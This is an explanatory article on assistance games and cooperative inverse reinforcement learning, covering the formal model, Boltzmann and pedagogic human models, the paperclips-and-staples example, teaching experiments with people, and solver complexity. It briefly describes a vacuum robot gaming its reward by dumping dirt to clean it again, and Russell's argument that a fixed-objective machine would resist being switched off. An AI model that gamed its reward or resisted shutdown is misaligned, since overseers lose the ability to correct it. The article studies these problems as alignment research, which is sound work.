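# Assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: what goes wrong when the human is assumed to be a rational teacher

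## What is an assistance game?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together towards the person's goal, which only the person knows. The two players are a human and a robot, which may be software. They receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. But the robot starts out not knowing what earns the reward, and has to learn this from the human's behaviour while helping her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game under that name, usually shortened to CIRL.

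"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) presents the assistance game as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to make a machine act on what people want rather than on a faulty written version of it. The worry goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure it is the right purpose. People are bad at writing purposes down. In an example the paper takes from a textbook, a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

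### The vocabulary, in one kitchen

Suppose a robot helps a woman make breakfast. The *state* is everything about the kitchen that matters at a given moment, such as whether the kettle is full and where the cups are. Each *action* leads to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action, say +10 when she gets the drink she wants and −1 for each minute she waits. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Together, these make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in every state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

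Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), keeps the environment and the goal separate in this definition. The separation matters because a robot with enough data can learn how kettles behave, but it can't learn what the woman wants from any amount of that data unless it also assumes something about how her wants affect what she does.

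If the robot doesn't know whether she wants tea or coffee today, part of the state is hidden from it, and the planning problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over the possibilities, which it updates using Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts at even odds, and she fills the kettle first on 80% of tea days and 40% of coffee days. When it sees her fill the kettle first, tea gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and coffee gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Dividing by the total gives tea a probability of two thirds. In general, the new belief in a goal is proportional to the old belief times the probability of the observed action under that goal. A classic result on POMDPs is that the belief is all an optimal policy needs from the history, so the robot can forget the rest.

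### Inverse reinforcement learning and its two flaws

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, by a researcher who joined the Berkeley group as an intern in 2017, recalls that many people then had a simple plan to collect a huge record of human behaviour, run IRL on it to recover human values, and train a machine to maximise the result. People knew at the time that this was naive. One difficulty is that behaviour alone is never enough to identify the reward function. If the woman drinks coffee every morning, she may like coffee, or she may reach for the tin out of a habit unrelated to what she likes. IRL gets round this by assuming that her behaviour is optimal, or nearly optimal, for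 her reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the idea that a robot should watch people, learn their reward function and act on it. The first is that, taken literally, this makes the robot adopt the human's reward as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning will correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but it will then try to get coffee for itself. The designer can easily repair this by making the robot's permanent objective to maximize reward *for the human*, so that what the robot learns only makes it better at serving that objective.

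The other, deeper flaw is that IRL treats what it observes as efficient performance of the task, which is often a poor way to teach. Someone who wants a robot to take over making the coffee would explain the steps, point out where the spare beans are, and show what to do if the pot has stood on the hot plate too long, rather than silently make a cup as fast as possible. The robot might ask about a button or make a bad first attempt. None of this fits the standard IRL set-up, in which an expert performs the task and the robot only watches. Assuming expert performance can also do harm, since the same paper proves that in some games a human does better by departing from expert performance.

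### The game, element by element

Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The kitchen example includes each of these elements.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of world states | kettle full or empty, where the cups are |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot | fill the kettle, open the coffee tin, fetch a cup |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | how likely the water is to boil in the next minute |
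| Θ | the set of possible reward parameters θ | tea, coffee |
| R | the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | +10 for the drink that θ names, −1 per minute of waiting |
| P₀ | the joint starting distribution over the first state and θ | an ordinary morning kitchen, even odds on tea |
| γ | the discount factor | how much a prompt drink matters |

The game starts with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose an action, receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and see each other's action. T then produces the next state. In some later versions, the players take turns. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), for example, the human moves first and the robot responds within the same step.

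The human's policy may depend on θ and on the whole history of states and actions, while the robot's policy may depend only on that history. Past rewards are not an input to the robot's policy, although the robot "receives" them. If the robot could observe its rewards, it might learn θ from a single one. Because it can't, the human's actions are its only evidence about θ once play has begun.

The value of the two policies together is the expected discounted sum E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)], where the expectation is also taken over the possible values of θ. An *optimal policy pair* is a human policy and a robot policy that jointly maximize this sum. Finding one is computationally hard except in small games. A *best response* is a policy that maximizes the sum when the other player's policy is fixed. Because a robot with a better idea of θ earns more reward for both players, the human has reason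 to teach and the robot has reason to learn, though the definition requires neither.

### How the robot reads an action

Bayes' rule needs the probability of each action under each goal, which is given by the human's policy. Filling the kettle is evidence that she wants tea only to the extent that she would have been less likely to fill it if she had wanted coffee. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac single out as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the belief update depends on the entire human policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. The robot therefore needs a model of the human before it can learn anything from her.

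The usual model of the human is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means she picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q). Q is the action's value, the total reward she can expect if she takes it and then acts as well as possible, and β sets how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose that on a tea day filling the kettle has a value of 2 and opening the coffee tin has a value of 1. With β = 1, the weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so she fills the kettle 73% of the time and opens the tin 27% of the time. With β = 3, she fills the kettle 95% of the time. At β = 0 she acts at random, and in the limit of large β she always takes the best action, choosing evenly among ties.

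β also determines how much the robot learns from the human's actions. Suppose the values are reversed on a coffee day, and the robot starts out thinking tea and coffee are equally likely. Seeing the human reach for the kettle once raises its belief that the human wants tea to 73% if it assumes β = 1, and to 95% if it assumes β = 3. A robot that assumes the human is careful will therefore draw a strong conclusion from a single movement, even if that movement was a mistake.

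Early IRL work assumed perfect rationality instead. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* gives two reasons for dropping this assumption: people are not fully rational, and the list of candidate reward functions almost certainly leaves out the true one. Under perfect rationality, a single mistake by the human permanently rules out her actual goal. Under the Boltzmann model, a mistake only makes that goal less likely, and her later actions can raise its probability again.

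How good her choices are is one thing, and what she is trying to do with them is another. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, define two kinds of human and two matching kinds of robot. The *literal human* pursues the goal directly, without regard to what the robot learns from it. The *literal robot* interprets her actions on that assumption, as standard IRL does. The *pedagogic human* knows that a literal robot is watching and chooses actions partly for what they will tell it. The *pragmatic robot* interprets actions as those of a pedagogic human. (Milli and Dragan mostly call it the pedagogic robot.)

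In their example, a robot watches a person cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed, the literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while the pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. A robot that starts with even odds on whether the grass is allowed then sees someone take the pavement. If the robot assumes the human is literal, this choice has probability 1/2 if the grass is allowed and 1 if it is forbidden, so the robot infers a one-in-three chance that the grass is allowed. The pragmatic robot assumes that the human is teaching and would have taken the grass if it were allowed, so it concludes with certainty that the grass is forbidden.

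Milli and Dragan's general formula describes a less strict teacher. She picks each demonstration with probability proportional to how strongly a literal robot would believe in the true goal after seeing it. When the grass is allowed, walking on it would raise that belief to 1 and walking on the pavement would put it at 1/3, so she takes the grass three times in four. A pragmatic robot that expects this teacher and sees her take the pavement still gives a one in five chance that the grass is allowed.

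The definition of a pedagogic human varies slightly between papers. In their experiments, Milli and Dragan model a human who receives the ordinary reward plus an adjustable bonus for every increase in the robot's belief in the true θ. If the bonus is zero, she is the literal human again. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac include no such bonus. Their pedagogic human values an action for its reward and for the help it is likely to draw from the robot, so she has no reason to tell the robot something it cannot use. This is closer to the game itself, where knowledge of θ increases reward only by changing what the players do.

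### From hidden goals to assistance games

Researchers studied assistants that plan around an unknown goal before CIRL. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described an assistant that solves a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's goal. Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010) called such problems hidden-goal MDPs, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues gave the full account in a 2014 journal article under the 2007 title. The goal might be the dish the user is cooking or the folder she is looking for on her computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and each of the user's actions but never the goal, and it may choose to do nothing. In two game-like environments with human subjects, and in a folder-navigation task, these assistants substantially reduced users' effort.

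Formally, the hidden-goal model closely resembles CIRL, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it can count as a special case. The important difference is how each treats π, the human's policy. Fern and colleagues include π in the tuple that defines the problem, as a given, like the physics of the kitchen. The policy need not be good, and in the basic model it depends only on the current state and the human's goal, so she cannot act differently because the assistant has misunderstood her. CIRL leaves π out of the problem description and treats it as something to solve for. It makes sense to ask whether the human would gain by teaching only when her policy is not fixed in advance.

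The term "assistance game" came later than "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL). Hadfield-Menell's thesis uses it for a family of models, with CIRL as the base case in which the objective is fixed and the human is fully informed. Others treat the two names as equivalent. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a newer version in which the same two players interact repeatedly and must learn to work together.

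Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, made the wider case for the approach in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. People cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine of this kind will eventually pursue the wrong thing. It will also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because almost any objective is easier to achieve if the machine is running. *Human Compatible* makes this point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible* describes as perhaps his most famous.

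Russell proposes three principles to replace the standard model: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In an assistance game, these correspond to the shared reward, the hidden θ and the robot's belief, which the human's actions update. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell argues that this uncertainty makes machines more controllable and more deferential, because a machine unsure of its objective can learn from a person who reaches for the off switch. Hadfield-Menell finds that the incentive to defer depends on how uncertain the robot is and how likely the human is to choose badly.

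According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, formalisms like the assistance game were never widely adopted in practice. By 2022 the default was to train a reward model on people's stated preferences and then optimise a neural network against it, with no human acting alongside the machine.

### What the model takes for granted

The game has only one human, so the robot never has to weigh her wishes against anyone else's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of people with competing objectives only as a possible extension. The human's θ is also static, so she may run out of coffee but cannot stop liking it, and nothing the robot does can change what she wants.

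The human also knows θ from the start. The former Berkeley intern found this assumption "very weird", since most people don't know whether they like durian until they have tried it, and spent the internship on a version without it. In Hadfield-Menell's example of what can go wrong, a newcomer to coffee samples several drinks to find a favourite, and a robot that assumes she already knows her taste mistakes her experiments for preferences.

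Finally, both players know the prior P₀. This lets the human work out what the robot believes at any moment, and so what it still needs to learn. It also means that the true θ is among the robot's candidates, which a real designer cannot guarantee. Hadfield-Menell imagines a coffee drinker on a weekly calorie budget who usually orders something rich and occasionally something light. If the robot's candidate goals don't include such a budget, it comes to treat the light orders as mistakes and ends up making only the rich drinks.

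The human and the robot can agree on the prior and still disagree about what actions mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal policy pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. A designer can program the robot's policy, but the human will bring her own, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it is infeasible to program both.

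## Why does the best human partner teach rather than simply act?

A human who shares a reward with a robot can raise that reward by doing the task well herself, or by choosing actions that help the robot do better afterwards. These two aims sometimes require different actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game about office supplies that is small enough to solve by hand.

### Paperclips and staples

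The game has two rounds. In the first, the human makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches her, and in the second round it makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where the reward parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, so a human with θ = 0 cares only about staples. The robot initially believes that every value of θ is equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this kind of game an apprenticeship game, in which the robot learns in one phase and works without the human in the next, the deployment phase.

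The robot gets no further evidence during its round, so it has to act on the belief it already has. By Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper, the robot's optimal policy in the deployment phase is to maximize reward for the mean θ of its belief. If that belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, the robot should act as though θ were 1/6. It then makes 90 staples, worth 75 on average, rather than 50 of each item, worth 50.

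Now suppose the human is an expert demonstrator of the kind IRL assumes. She takes whichever action earns the most on her own turn and ignores its effect on the robot. Two staples earn her 2(1 − θ), two paperclips earn 2θ, and one of each earns 1. She therefore makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, two paperclips whenever it is above, and one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

A robot that expects this behaviour will infer from two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Its best response is to make 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 on average. By the same reasoning, it responds to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because these are worth 50 in total, while 90 of either kind would be worth 45.

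This works badly for a woman with θ = 0.49, who slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns 1 and the robot adds 50, for a total of 51. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

The same comparison works for any θ. Two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. One of each is at least as good as two staples when 92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, or θ ≥ 41/92. It is at least as good as two paperclips when 92θ ≤ 51, or θ ≤ 51/92. So her best response is to make one of each for every θ in [41/92, 51/92], which is roughly 0.446 to 0.554.

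The robot has no reason to change its replies once she behaves this way. One of each now means that her value lies in a range centred on 0.5, for which 50 of each is still best, and two staples mean a stronger preference for staples than before. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify it as the best one in this game.

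She teaches only when the robot's turn gains more from it than her own turn loses. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each for any value between 4/9 and 5/9, which is slightly wider than the range in which she makes one of each. At θ = 0.445, making one of each would lead the robot to the right choice, but she would lose 0.11 on her own turn to gain 0.05 on the robot's, so she makes two staples.

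Theorem 3 shows that in some apprenticeship games, the human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is to give a different kind of demonstration. In symbols, br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the expert policy and br means "best response to". The theorem establishes only that such games exist. In this game, the benefit of teaching is slight because the two policies differ in only 11% of cases. Averaged over all values of θ, the two players earn 69 if the human acts as an expert and about 69.3 if she teaches.

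The theorem still matters for design because IRL's assumption that users give expert demonstrations gives them a reason not to. When θ is 0.49 and she makes one of each, a robot that expects an expert wrongly becomes certain that θ is 0.5, but it then makes the right batch of supplies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly rather than ones that maximize immediate reward. They add that wrong assumptions about users notoriously expose software bugs, and cite the investigation into the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine.

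### Teaching a route across a grid

The office game has only three possible demonstrations to compare. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a shortcut that works when the reward is a weighted sum of features. They tested it with a robot on a grid. Each feature measures how close the robot is to a particular spot, and θ lists the weights, each between −1 and 1, so the robot should approach some spots and avoid others.

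The robot in this experiment learns by maximum-entropy IRL. This method assumes that better routes are exponentially likelier, and looks for weights that would produce the feature totals it has observed. A good teacher should therefore give it a route whose totals resemble those it would expect to see under the true θ. The shortcut picks the route τ that maximizes

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) lists the feature totals along the route, and φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with the true θ. The first term is the reward the human collects along the route. The second is a penalty for misleading the robot, and η sets the penalty's weight.

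A simulated human steers from the centre of the map for half of the available time. The robot then starts from a random position and has to earn reward without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random reward parameters for maps with 3 features and another 500 for maps with 10. For each, they tried both an expert demonstration and an instructive one. Their main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred θ instead of the true one.

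Instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret than expert ones and did better on two measures of how closely the inferred reward resembled the true one. One of the maps may explain the difference. The expert heads straight for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is, while the instructive route visits both areas of high reward. No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew exactly which learning algorithm the robot was running. The result therefore shows that teaching can help, but not how much of that benefit an ordinary user would achieve.

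A follow-up experiment varied β, which sets how rational the robot expects the human to be in the Boltzmann model. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any route. If it expects perfect behaviour, the human cannot show it which θ is hers, because many values of θ have the same best route. If the robot allows for some error, a detour can count as evidence about θ. The simulated teacher chose her routes deliberately and made no random slips, yet the robot still did better when it expected some.

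### A robot that knows it has a teacher

So far the human has adapted to a robot that assumes she is an expert. If the robot realizes that she is teaching, it will interpret her actions differently, which may give her a reason to act differently, and so on without end.

Psychologists had already dealt with this regress in their work on how people teach each other. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, described teacher and learner with two linked equations. The teacher picks an example d to convey an idea h, and the learner works backwards from the example to the idea:

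- P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α
- P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. Milli and Dragan's teacher in the park follows the first equation with α = 1 and a literal learner. Shafto and colleagues instead require both equations to hold at once. One way to solve them is to start with a guess about the teacher, work out how a learner would respond, revise the teacher accordingly, and repeat until nothing changes, which gives a *fixed point*. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people go through these steps in their heads.

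They tested the model with a game in which a teacher shows a learner where a rectangle is by marking points inside or outside it. Two points in opposite corners are far more useful than random points inside the rectangle, provided the learner expects helpful points and draws the tightest rectangle around them. The 18 students who played the teacher strongly preferred corners. After adjusting for area, 87% of their inside points were in corners, and 97% of their outside points were in the band closest to the rectangle's edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves showed no significant tendency to do this.

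Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) brought this idea into the assistance game in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. They changed the human's goal from getting the learner to believe the right thing, as in Shafto's model, to getting the job done.

Their human is Boltzmann-rational, but the value Q that governs her choices now depends on the robot's current belief as well as on the state, the two actions and θ. An action that corrects a mistaken belief has a higher Q because of the help that will follow. The robot uses these same choice probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the highest expected Q. The definition is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the right interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve the problem backwards from the last step, finding a fixed point at each step. They assume that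 the human sees the robot's action before choosing her own, and that she can work out what the robot believes.

Their test was a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, with no spinach. In one scenario the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach then, so the pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but assumes that she is acting as if it already knew the recipe, and it never works out what she wants.

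Fisac and colleagues then computed how often each pair would make the right dish when there are four possible recipes and the robot starts with no idea which one she wants.

| How rational the human is | Expert human with literal robot | Pedagogic human with pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching is of little use when the human's choices are very noisy, since the robot can't tell a hint from a slip, but at β = 5 teaching more than doubles the success rate. Fisac and colleagues take their work to show that value alignment is possible "not just in theory, but also in practice", which is too strong a claim for a calculation about simulated cooks. Each column of the table also pairs a robot with exactly the kind of human it is designed for, so the results don't show what a pragmatic robot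 would do with a human who isn't teaching.

### Do people really demonstrate differently when they teach?

The best evidence that people teach rather than simply act comes from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), in which some people were asked to perform a task and others to show it to a partner. The paper's model of showing has the same form as Shafto's teacher equation, with whole routes as the examples and a literal observer as the learner.

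In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. The "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, while the "Show" group earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Any route that ends on the goal eventually reveals it, but some routes keep a rival goal plausible for longer. On trials where the model predicted a difference, people in the Show group took the more revealing route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the Do group. The Show group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, a difference the model had not predicted.

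The second experiment was closer to an assistance game. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Demonstrators knew which colours were safe. People in the Do group took efficient routes to the goal. People in the Show group went out of their way to step on different safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back over tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the Do group. Ho and colleagues then fed the routes to a standard IRL algorithm that did not model teaching, and it recovered the true rewards better from the Show group. This agrees with the simulated navigation results, which also showed that a literal robot can benefit from teaching without modelling it.

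Human observers benefit too. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), new participants watched the recorded routes and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times as high for Show routes as for Do routes. When observers knew that the demonstrator was trying to communicate, their odds rose by a further factor of about 1.14. Most of the benefit therefore came from the demonstrator's behaviour rather than the observer's more sophisticated reading of it.

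The payments in the coloured-tile experiment closely match those in the office supplies game. Demonstrators in the Show group earned points for their own route, and the experimenters told them that their partner's points on a new grid would be added to their bonus, so they received the apprentice's reward as well as their own. But the instructions also told them to show their partner which colours were safe, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the incentive from that of the request. The partner was also a person, not a robot. And unlike the woman at θ = 0.49, demonstrators sacrificed very little to teach. Safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points.

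In a further experiment in *Communication in Action*, demonstrators lost one point for each step and ten for each dangerous tile, so any extra steps they took to teach lowered their score. Some tiles might let a player jump over the danger, and demonstrators had to convey how these tiles worked rather than what was worth having. Ho and colleagues again found that a model of someone planning to influence an observer's beliefs predicted people's behaviour best. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that people do more than perform a task efficiently when they demonstrate it, at least when they know that someone will learn from them.

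### Conventions that nobody has agreed

Teaching works only if both players attach the same meaning to an action, and the reward alone may not determine that meaning. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. The obvious code is to press the button that matches the object. But if she expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue to get it, and the robot should respond accordingly. Both codes are equilibria and work equally well.

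The same thing can happen with paperclips and staples. Suppose the robot answers two paperclips with 90 staples, and two staples with 90 paperclips. A woman who cares only about staples should then make two paperclips, because she gives up two staples on her own turn and gets 90 on the robot's. If she does this, the robot's reply is correct. This reversed code earns 68.3 on average, only about one point less than the sensible one. But if she uses the sensible code and the robot uses the reversed one, she makes two staples and the robot responds with 90 paperclips she doesn't want. The average then falls to 24.8, a loss of nearly two thirds.

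The optimal policy pair avoids this danger by definition, because it assumes that the players have coordinated perfectly beforehand and already share any code they need. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how to compute the pair by treating the game as a single POMDP, with one planner choosing both policies. They leave to later work the question of how two independent players could arrive at policies that suit each other.

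People can settle on a convention without discussing it. Fisac and colleagues point to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone, such as matching the colour of the button to the colour of the object. Shafto and colleagues get a single solution from their equations by fixing where the reasoning starts, usually with examples not chosen to be helpful. The derivation for the office game similarly began with a human who simply makes what she likes best, so two staples already meant a taste for staples before any teaching took place.

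A shared starting point may not be enough if the players reason to different depths. The pragmatic robot of Fisac and colleagues assumes that the human has reached the fixed point, where her choices and its interpretations fit each other exactly. Ho and colleagues model a demonstrator who stops reasoning much earlier. She plans for an observer who takes her actions literally, without considering one who knows that she is teaching.

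## Why are these games hard to solve, and what is computed instead?

Even if the human and the robot agree on what her actions mean, the best pair of policies is hard to compute because each player must plan around what the other knows. In planning theory, an assistance game is a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several players earn one shared reward and each may see only part of the situation.

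Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compared how hard three kinds of planning are when the number of steps is limited. An MDP can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, and exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more players is complete for a still harder class, NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). No polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist, and any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. With an unlimited number of steps, finding the exact optimum is undecidable, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method that gets within any chosen distance of it.

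The proof by Bernstein and colleagues shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a game about tiling a floor that has exponentially many squares, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Two players each see one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has seen. They lose a point if their answers break the rules. To be sure of never losing a point, they have to agree beforehand on a legal tiling of the whole floor, and finding out whether one exists is NEXP-complete.

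### One planner for both players

CIRL avoids the worst of this because both players observe the state and each other's actions, and the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single planner. They borrow the method from control theory, where *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) develops it for a general class of problems.

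An imaginary coordinator sees only what both players can see, and so doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action, such as "fetch a cup", and gives the human a *decision rule*, such as "fill the kettle if you want tea, and open the tin if you want coffee". She follows the rule using her own θ. The coordinator wrote the rule, so when it sees her action, it knows what the action implies about θ.

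By Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper, for every policy pair in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. The hidden state in the coordinator's problem consists of the world state and θ, so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's observation history.

The reduction also explains why the robot needs to remember only its belief about θ. An optimal POMDP policy can depend on the past only through the current belief, and the coordinator and the robot have the same belief about θ because they have observed the same things. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and the human's depend only on those and θ.

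But the coordinator has a very large number of actions to choose from. Each one pairs a robot action with a decision rule, which specifies a human action for every possible θ. There are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| decision rules and |Aᴿ| robot actions, so if both players have three actions and there are two possible drinks, the coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27 choices at every step. With 10 drinks it has 177,147, and with 20 it has more than 10 billion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem may still be very challenging.

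### Skipping the decision rules

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows that a planner can skip almost all of these rules and still reach the optimum. The method works because value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, starts at the last step and moves backwards. By the time it considers a plan for the robot, it has already computed what each continuation of that plan is worth for every θ.

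Suppose the robot plans to fetch a cup now, then bring a teabag if the human fills the kettle or the coffee pot if she opens the tin. If she wants tea, the rest of the plan is worth 10 after she fills the kettle and 1 after she opens the tin; if she wants coffee, the values are 2 and 9. A rational human who expects this plan will fill the kettle for tea and open the tin for coffee. The planner can find her best action for each drink by comparing these values. With 20 drinks and three actions, it compares 60 values per plan instead of trying 3.5 billion ways to assign an action to each drink.

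A *Bellman update* calculates the value of a plan from the values of whatever follows its first step. Let σ be a plan in which the robot takes action aᴿ now and continues with plan v(aᴴ) after seeing the human do aᴴ. Write s for the world state together with θ, and α for the value of a plan. The human's value for each action is then

Q(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σₛ′ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) × α_v(aᴴ)(s′),

and the modified update is

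α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × max over aᴴ of Q(s, aᴴ, σ).

Malik and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal solution and cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. They tested it on a simulated kitchen in which a human and a robot prepare one of several recipes and only the human knows which. With two ingredients, the exact algorithms took the following times:

| Number of recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
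|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients made the game harder to solve than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard algorithm failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Each ingredient adds another human action, and the robot's plan must specify what to do after every action the human might take, so the number of plans still grows quickly under the modified update.

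For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues added their update to two approximate solvers. One, point-based value iteration, computes values only for a sample of beliefs. With five ingredients, the standard version found nothing of value after an hour, while the modified version reached the maximum value with five, six and seven ingredients. The other, POMCP, estimates values by simulating many possible futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, it reached an average value of 0.63 with their update and 0.43 without it.

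### Humans who make mistakes

The coordinator's solution assumes that the human always follows her rule. This assumption is unnecessary if the modified update replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. These probabilities must depend on her Q-values, as they do for a Boltzmann-rational human. The earlier kitchen calculation by Fisac and colleagues also allowed for Boltzmann errors, but it used a coarse grid of beliefs and was not guaranteed to find the optimum.

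Training the robot to expect human mistakes made little difference in one test by Malik and colleagues. They paired robots trained on different models of the human with different kinds of simulated human, using four recipes and three ingredients. When the human was pedagogic and made Boltzmann errors, a robot trained to expect this behaviour made the right recipe 96.9% of the time, compared with 96.1% for a robot trained to expect a flawless pedagogic human. The human's own behaviour mattered far more. Averaged over the four robots, the success rate was 94% with a flawless pedagogic human, 91% with an error-prone pedagogic human, 70% with a flawless literal human and 41% with an error-prone literal human.

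Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people worked with two virtual robots. One robot had learned the CIRL solution, and the other expected a literal human. Across all tasks, the CIRL robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08), though it did significantly better on the hardest ones, which had five possible recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL robot. One participant said that with either robot she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

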